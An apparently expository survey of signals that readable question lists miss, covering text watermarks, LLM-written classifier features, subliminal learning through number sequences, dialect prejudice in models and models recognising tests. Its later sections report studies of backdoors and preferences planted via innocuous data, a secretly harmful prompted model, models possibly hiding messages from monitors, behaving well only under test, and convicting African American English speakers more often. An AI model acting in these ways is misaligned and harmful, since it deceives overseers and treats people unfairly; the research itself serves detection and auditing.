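These scores average 1 in ordinary text. They are higher in watermarked text because the program writes a 1 only when u is fairly small. Their average there is 1 + 0.69H, where H is the model's uncertainty about the bit. If the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability for each of 100 bits (H = 1), the scores should add up to about 169, compared with 100 for ordinary text. The standard deviation for ordinary text is 10, so the watermark is easy to detect. If the model gives one value of each bit a 99% probability, the expected total is only about 106, so predictable wording weakens this watermark too.

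Using the same numbers for every response would leave a pattern across responses. The program therefore writes the beginning of each response normally, then combines it with the key to generate the numbers for the rest.

We can state and understand the question "Do the bits of this text score unusually high with this key?", and as with SynthID-Text, a program with the key can answer it. Without the key, nobody can find the question in a feasible amount of time, and no other question can replace it. If a program could efficiently answer some question whose answer was "yes" more often for watermarked text, that program would be a successful D. *SoK* (2024), a review of watermarking methods, uses the same reasoning to show that no efficient measure of text quality can detect a difference.

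But an embedding followed by a readout is also an efficient program, so it fails too. Training it on labelled examples doesn't help, because D can already collect examples from both models. Both representations are at chance and the gap between them is essentially zero, so this isn't an example of something that embeddings capture and questions miss.

If the makers of the embedding had the key and used it to compute one of its entries, there would be a gap until they shared the key with the people writing the questions.

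The watermark also shows how usable information differs from total information. With unlimited computing power, we could try every possible key on a large collection of the model's outputs and see which one produces high scores. The text therefore contains the information, but no efficient readout can use any of it. This assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which cryptographers routinely rely on but nobody has proved.

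A rule can be short and still be hard to find. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) bases an undetectable watermark on functions that are hard to learn from noisy examples. One candidate function checks whether the number of 1s in 10 chosen positions of a random 1,024-bit string is odd. There are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose the positions, and any nine of the right ones reveal nothing about the answer. In the earlier translation example, more data helped because each weak cue pointed slightly toward the right answer. No single position does that here, and if some of the odd/even labels are randomly wrong, nobody knows an efficient way to find all ten positions.

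Even having a network's weights may not be enough to find a hidden rule. Christ and colleagues mention earlier work that used cryptography to plant undetectable backdoors in neural networks. We can include such a network in a question and still not know what to ask about it.

### Letting language models write the programs

Most text classification tasks don't hide their signals on purpose, so searching for good programs may work. Poesia and Sampaio tested this on the problem of distinguishing human essays, stories and news articles from ones by ChatGPT and Claude. In one of their two methods, a language model writes features in rounds:

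1. The model writes ten Python functions, each of which turns a text into a number.
2. A program fits a random forest to all the features so far and measures how important each one is.
3. The model sees the most important features and a random sample of the others, then writes ten more.

The other method grows a single decision tree. It repeatedly finds the branch with the most errors, shows the model some labelled texts from that branch, and asks it for features that would separate them. Both methods use at most 1,000 features, and a forest of 500 trees makes the final predictions.

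This table shows F1 scores out of 100.

| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| Predictability alone | 81.5 |
| GPTZero | 93.1 |
| RoBERTa, a trained neural network | 98.1 |
| Ghostbuster, the detector published with the dataset | 99.0 |
| Program-written features, best version | 98.8 |

One of the most important features was the share of quotation marks that are curly. In human texts it was nearly always 0 or 1, probably because a person's software produces one kind or the other, while machine-written texts often mixed the two. A linear readout would do badly with this number, since human texts lie at both ends of the scale, but a decision tree can pick out the middle. Once we know the pattern, we can ask "Does the text mix curly and straight quotation marks?" and a linear readout can use the answer.

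So programs can match a neural network on a text task, at least an easy one. The texts came from early chatbots, and the training and test texts came from the same collection, so some of the features may be artifacts of it. In Huang and colleagues' test on newer models, simple features such as sentence length and punctuation detected almost no machine-written passages, although nobody had searched for the best features.

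The programs did less well on images. On small pictures of clothing, the best version was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 90.9% for a neural network and 88.3% for a forest that used the raw pixels. The language model hadn't seen any of the pictures, which makes good features harder to write. Poesia and Sampaio also point out that each of their features is computed directly from the input, so it can't build on other features the way later layers of a neural network build on earlier ones.

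A program's answers are exact and repeatable, and they require no language model once the search is over. The whole system can still be hard to understand. A person can read one 30-line function, but some of the chess models use up to 50,000 lines of code and combine the results with hundreds of trees.

Readable features did help explain one mistake by a model the researchers trained to tell land birds from water birds. The model correctly classified every land bird photographed on land but only 84% of those on a water background. For one misclassified bird, two of the three most influential features were measures of vegetation.

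Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, search for questions in plain language instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes ten yes/no questions and answers them for each text. It then receives the texts that a linear readout got wrong and the drop in accuracy when each question is removed, and replaces the least useful questions. This cycle repeats up to 15 times. Each dataset had 500 examples, 400 of them for training. The table shows the percentage of the other 100 classified correctly.

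| Task | Word weights | First ten questions | Ten questions after the search | Asking the model for the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (4 classes) | 80.0 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| Emotion (7 classes) | 31.3 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| Credit risk (2 classes) | 62.3 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |
| Average | 57.9 | 60.9 | 63.8 | 59.7 |

The search improved the questions for emotions and credit risk, mostly in the first few rounds. Of the ten original questions, it kept only one for news, three for emotions and two for credit risk, so the model's first questions were rarely the best. But each score is an average over three test sets of 100 examples, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The study also didn't include an opaque embedding, so we can't tell how much of a gap remains.

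For credit risk, where the texts were written-out credit records, the search produced questions such as whether the number of trades insolvent for over 60 days is at least 1. A program could answer that exactly. The best lists for such data may therefore use programs for counts and thresholds and a language model for questions such as whether a text contains a concrete threat.

The same kind of search could help explain a residual. *FunL2O* (2026), which has language models write features for solving optimisation problems, treats each successful program as a hypothesis about what the original representation lacked. For text, we could score each new program by how much it adds to the existing answers. But if programs can be any length, the highest-scoring one might contain a copy of the embedding network. The search would need a length limit, or a person to reject programs they can't understand.

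## Is the missed signal mostly nuisance, or does it matter for safety?

Better questions might eventually capture much of the residual, but not all of it is worth capturing. A variable is a nuisance if it affects the data but is irrelevant to what someone wants to know. For example, word frequency is a nuisance for a program that sorts news articles by topic, because two reports on the same trial belong together even if one uses rarer words. In a study of reading difficulty, though, it is one of the main things to measure.

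### When leaving a signal out helps

Signals that come from how people collected or labelled a dataset often disappear in new data. If a question list omits crowd workers' writing habits or the brightness of one hospital's scans, a readout can't depend on them.

Suppose a question captures a feature that matches the label 80% of the time in any dataset. An opaque embedding captures the same feature, plus an artifact that matches the label 90% of the time in the training data. If the two cues are independent within each class and the classes are equally common, the best readout of the embedding follows the artifact whenever they disagree, so it is right 90% of the time on similar data. In a new dataset where the artifact is unrelated to the label, the readout is right only 50% of the time, while the question is still right 80% of the time.

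Wegmann and colleagues measured such a trade-off in an authorship experiment, with topic as the unreliable cue. Training on comments from the same conversation lowered AUC by 0.08 when topic was informative and raised it by 0.11 when it wasn't. The neural correction to Gram2vec also lost more than 70% of its benefit on a different kind of English writing. Neither experiment used answers to questions, so this is indirect evidence that question lists generalise better.

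Readability is also a poor guide to which signals will keep predicting labels on new data. "Does the sentence contain a negation?" is easy to understand, but the answer predicts the label in the inference data because of the crowd workers' habits. Yet the image patterns that Ilyas and colleagues call incomprehensible to people still predicted labels on ordinary new photographs.

### Learning a preference from numbers

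Some signals that look like meaningless noise can change how a model behaves. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed this with an experiment that other groups have since repeated many times:

1. A hidden instruction tells a language model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, and a program discards any reply that contains anything else.
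3. A student, which is a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining sequences.
4. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student that trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

The student often acquires the teacher's preference. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría extended the experiment to politicians in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). After training on 10,000 sequences from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump, a Qwen model named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

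The effect varies by animal and model. In the same study, Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teacher models that favored those animals. A Gemma model showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and a Ministral model showed almost none.

Transfer also depends on how the student is trained. Most of these experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, whose number is set by the rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all of the model's weights. Transfer also depended on the context. A student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

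Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the conclusion that LoRA causes the effect. The peak disappeared when they chose a suitable learning rate for each rank. With 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, the student with the smallest adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. They report each student at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, so 87% is closer to a worst case than to a typical result. Still, the same number sequences can transfer a preference strongly in one training run and barely at all in another.

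### Can anyone find the preference in the numbers?

Reading the number sequences doesn't help identify which ones came from a teacher model with a particular preference, and simple statistics don't help much. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the numbers of a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones, and its AUC was only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

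Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, had more success with probabilities. He used a base model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't been trained to act as an assistant. It scored each number sequence x twice, once after a description of an assistant that loves owls and once after a description of one that loves trains:

Λ(x) = log P(x | owl description) − log P(x | train description)

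This score had an AUC of 0.62 for a single sequence and 0.96 when Amram added up the scores of 30 sequences from the same teacher. He also asked two models directly which assistant had written the sequences, and combined each model's answers in the same way. Both did much worse, with an AUC of 0.68 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for the model that wrote the numbers.

The jump in AUC from 0.62 with one sequence to 0.96 with 30 is about what we would expect from a distributed feature. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart, the AUC is Φ(d/√2). An AUC of 0.62 implies d is about 0.43. Adding 30 independent scores multiplies d by √30, to 2.37, which gives an AUC of 0.95. By the same calculation, an AUC of 0.53 would rise to 0.66 with 30 sequences, if that slight advantage is real. A near-chance result on single sequences therefore doesn't show that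 a large dataset is clean.

When asked to choose between an owl-loving teacher and one without any instruction, the model that wrote the numbers was wrong almost every time, with an AUC of 0.02, while the probability method had an AUC of 0.70. A readout trained on labelled examples could give the model's answer a negative weight and separate the two teachers almost perfectly, but this would be leakage.

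Amram also tested a more worrying instruction, which told a model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to, and should therefore act helpful and honest. The model then gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as what to do with too much change from a cashier, and Amram removed any suspicious answers. With 30 answers, the base model's probabilities distinguished this model from an ordinary one with an AUC of 0.94. GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 when asked directly, and the model that wrote the answers scored 0.36.

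Some of that 0.94 may come from detecting that there is a hidden instruction, whatever it says. A vaguer description, of an assistant with some hidden intention, worked just as well, and it also picked out owl-loving models, whose instruction contains no secret. However, the original descriptions distinguished a secretly harmful model from a secretly friendly one with an AUC of 0.88. The method requires a list of suspected intentions to compare, and Amram tested it only on models with 7 billion parameters.

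### A signal that depends on the learner

Cloud and colleagues found little or no transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models. They explain this with an argument that Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, develops further. In simplified form, let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher, and let J describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about JΔ. If a copy of the base model learns to imitate the teacher by reducing the squared difference, its first step is in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

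Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The first training step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. In an unrelated model, the same trait corresponds to a different change in weights, and an overlap is not guaranteed.

This argument doesn't directly cover a teacher that has a hidden instruction but unchanged weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that such an instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. These vectors helped a model predict its own trait-influenced numbers, but adding OLMo's vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

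A shared base model isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the teacher and student had in common, mostly using very small Pythia models. They counted the runs in which the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column shows the median increase in those runs.

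| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models occurs but is much weaker. The strongest cases between Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

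The signal depends largely on the relation between the numbers and the model that learns from them. An embedding from an unrelated model may miss it, just as a question list does. The gap would then be zero even though training on the numbers would change the student, so a small gap does not prove that a dataset is safe to train on.

Reading a signal may be easier than learning from it. In Amram's test with the secretly harmful model, a base model from a different family still had an AUC of 0.82, while an assistant model from that family had only 0.61, even with the exact instructions. Amram suggests that base models resemble one another because they train on similar text.

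Part of the signal can also be a surface statistic. Tang and colleagues made sequences by drawing numbers at random, with the same frequencies as the first numbers in the teacher's replies. These sequences kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. A program could compute such frequencies exactly, so a question list could include them. But nobody could tell from the frequencies that they lead to a preference for elephants.

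More serious traits than a harmless favourite animal can also transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students learned a backdoor from number sequences. They answered in French after seeing a female name, although the sequences contained no names or French. Another student learned to cheat in a chess game, but it was also trained on the teacher's 32 highest probabilities for each token, which a reader of the text would not see.

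Ordinary prose may be easier to inspect than numbers. Feng and colleagues describe follow-up work on a version in which the teacher answers everyday instructions and a filter removes references to the teacher's preference. People and language models could often still identify the preference by reading the answers. But models might deliberately hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text, and a monitor that considers only the text's apparent meaning would miss them.

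### Judging a speaker by dialect

Sometimes the missed signal is easy to describe and still harmful. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each tweet into a prompt that asked what its writer was like, without mentioning race, and compared the probabilities of different answers. Tests with unpaired tweets gave similar results.

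The 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-4, associated African American English with words such as "lazy", "dirty" and "ignorant". The researchers also described trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. The models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they favoured death over life in prison in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

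If a question list covers only meaning, a tweet and its translation get the same answers, so no readout of those answers can predict that a model will convict one writer and acquit the other. But the missing questions are easy to write. Hofmann and colleagues tested eight grammatical and spelling features, including "finna" for the near future and "ain't" as a general negation, and each one evoked the stereotypes. Texts with more of these features evoked the stereotypes more strongly.

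Dialect also shows that whether a signal is a nuisance depends on the purpose. An employer who uses questions to compare applicants should leave dialect out, but someone auditing the employer's model needs to measure it. Omitting questions about dialect isn't enough if the answerer is prejudiced. The question "Does the applicant seem intelligent?" would reintroduce the bias, since the models in the study consistently judged speakers of African American English to have lower IQs.

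Asking a model about its attitudes can give false reassurance. When the prompt named African Americans, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, described them much more favourably than GPT-3 did, but its judgments based on dialect were no better.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) still found dialect bias in newer tests, reported in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They had LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-class model rate two versions of the same tweets, one of them in African American English, on 12 traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The African American English versions got worse ratings, and the difference grew when the models saw both versions side by side, as they might when ranking job applicants. It grew further when the prompt named the dialect, so the training that makes models careful when a race is named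 doesn't seem to extend to dialects. Training LLaMA to give both versions the same score reduced the bias for some traits, but not reliably in side-by-side comparisons. These models date from 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found dialect bias in housing-related judgments in a study that included two Nigerian varieties of English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during training, often disfavour African American English. If they do, training could reinforce the prejudice in models that learn from those scores.

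### Recognising a test

A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only during tests. Needham and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could tell the two apart well above chance, though not as well as people could.

Some possible cues are easy to ask about, such as a multiple-choice format or an implausibly convenient opportunity to misbehave. Others could be spread over many small habits of test writers, like the differences between translated and original English in the earlier example. The wording of a test can also hint at the right answer, as it did in Mullick and Tüzün's memory questions.

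A model may be wrong about what gave a test away, as Claude Opus 5.5 seems to have been in its remarks about dates in human texts. To find out which cues matter, we would have to rewrite each suspected cue and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The habits of test writers are a nuisance for most purposes, but in safety testing they may determine whether the results mean anything.

### How to decide whether a missed signal matters

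To help decide whether a particular signal matters, we can check whether it changes behaviour, whether removing it changes the outcome, and whether it holds on new data.

To check whether a signal changes behaviour, we need to vary it and keep everything else the same, as Hofmann and colleagues did with paired tweets. Detecting a signal doesn't show that it changes behaviour. Amram could detect the secretly harmful model from its answers, but when he gave it opportunities to cause harm, it did so no more often than the ordinary model. The rate was 5.8% in 120 samples, which is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 12%, so he could have missed a small difference.

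We can test whether an outcome depends on a signal by removing the signal and comparing the result with removing something unrelated of the same size. Madl trained student models to imitate a teacher's word probabilities but excluded a company's name from the training. The students' probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average. In a language model, each word has an output vector that helps determine its probability, and the teacher's preference for the name leaked through words whose vectors resembled the name's. When Madl removed this resemblance, the leak almost disappeared, while random edits of the same size left it intact. The leak therefore depended on those similar words, and deleting the name from the training data would not have stopped it.

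The new data in the last check should resemble the conditions in which people will use the system. An audit of training data should therefore use the intended student model and training method, since one student may learn a preference that another does not. A signal can also matter even if it is useful only on some text. If a model recognises one company's safety tests by their formatting, the cue invalidates that company's results even though it is useless on other text.

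None of these studies estimates how much of the gap between questions and embeddings matters for safety. A single percentage would be hard to interpret, because dialect might account for very little of an embedding's variance and still change a verdict, and a subliminal signal might not be part of the gap at all. Measuring the gap for one harmful outcome at a time would be more informative. For example, researchers could try to predict which version of a tweet leads a model to convict, first using questions about meaning, then adding questions about dialect, and finally using an opaque embedding instead.
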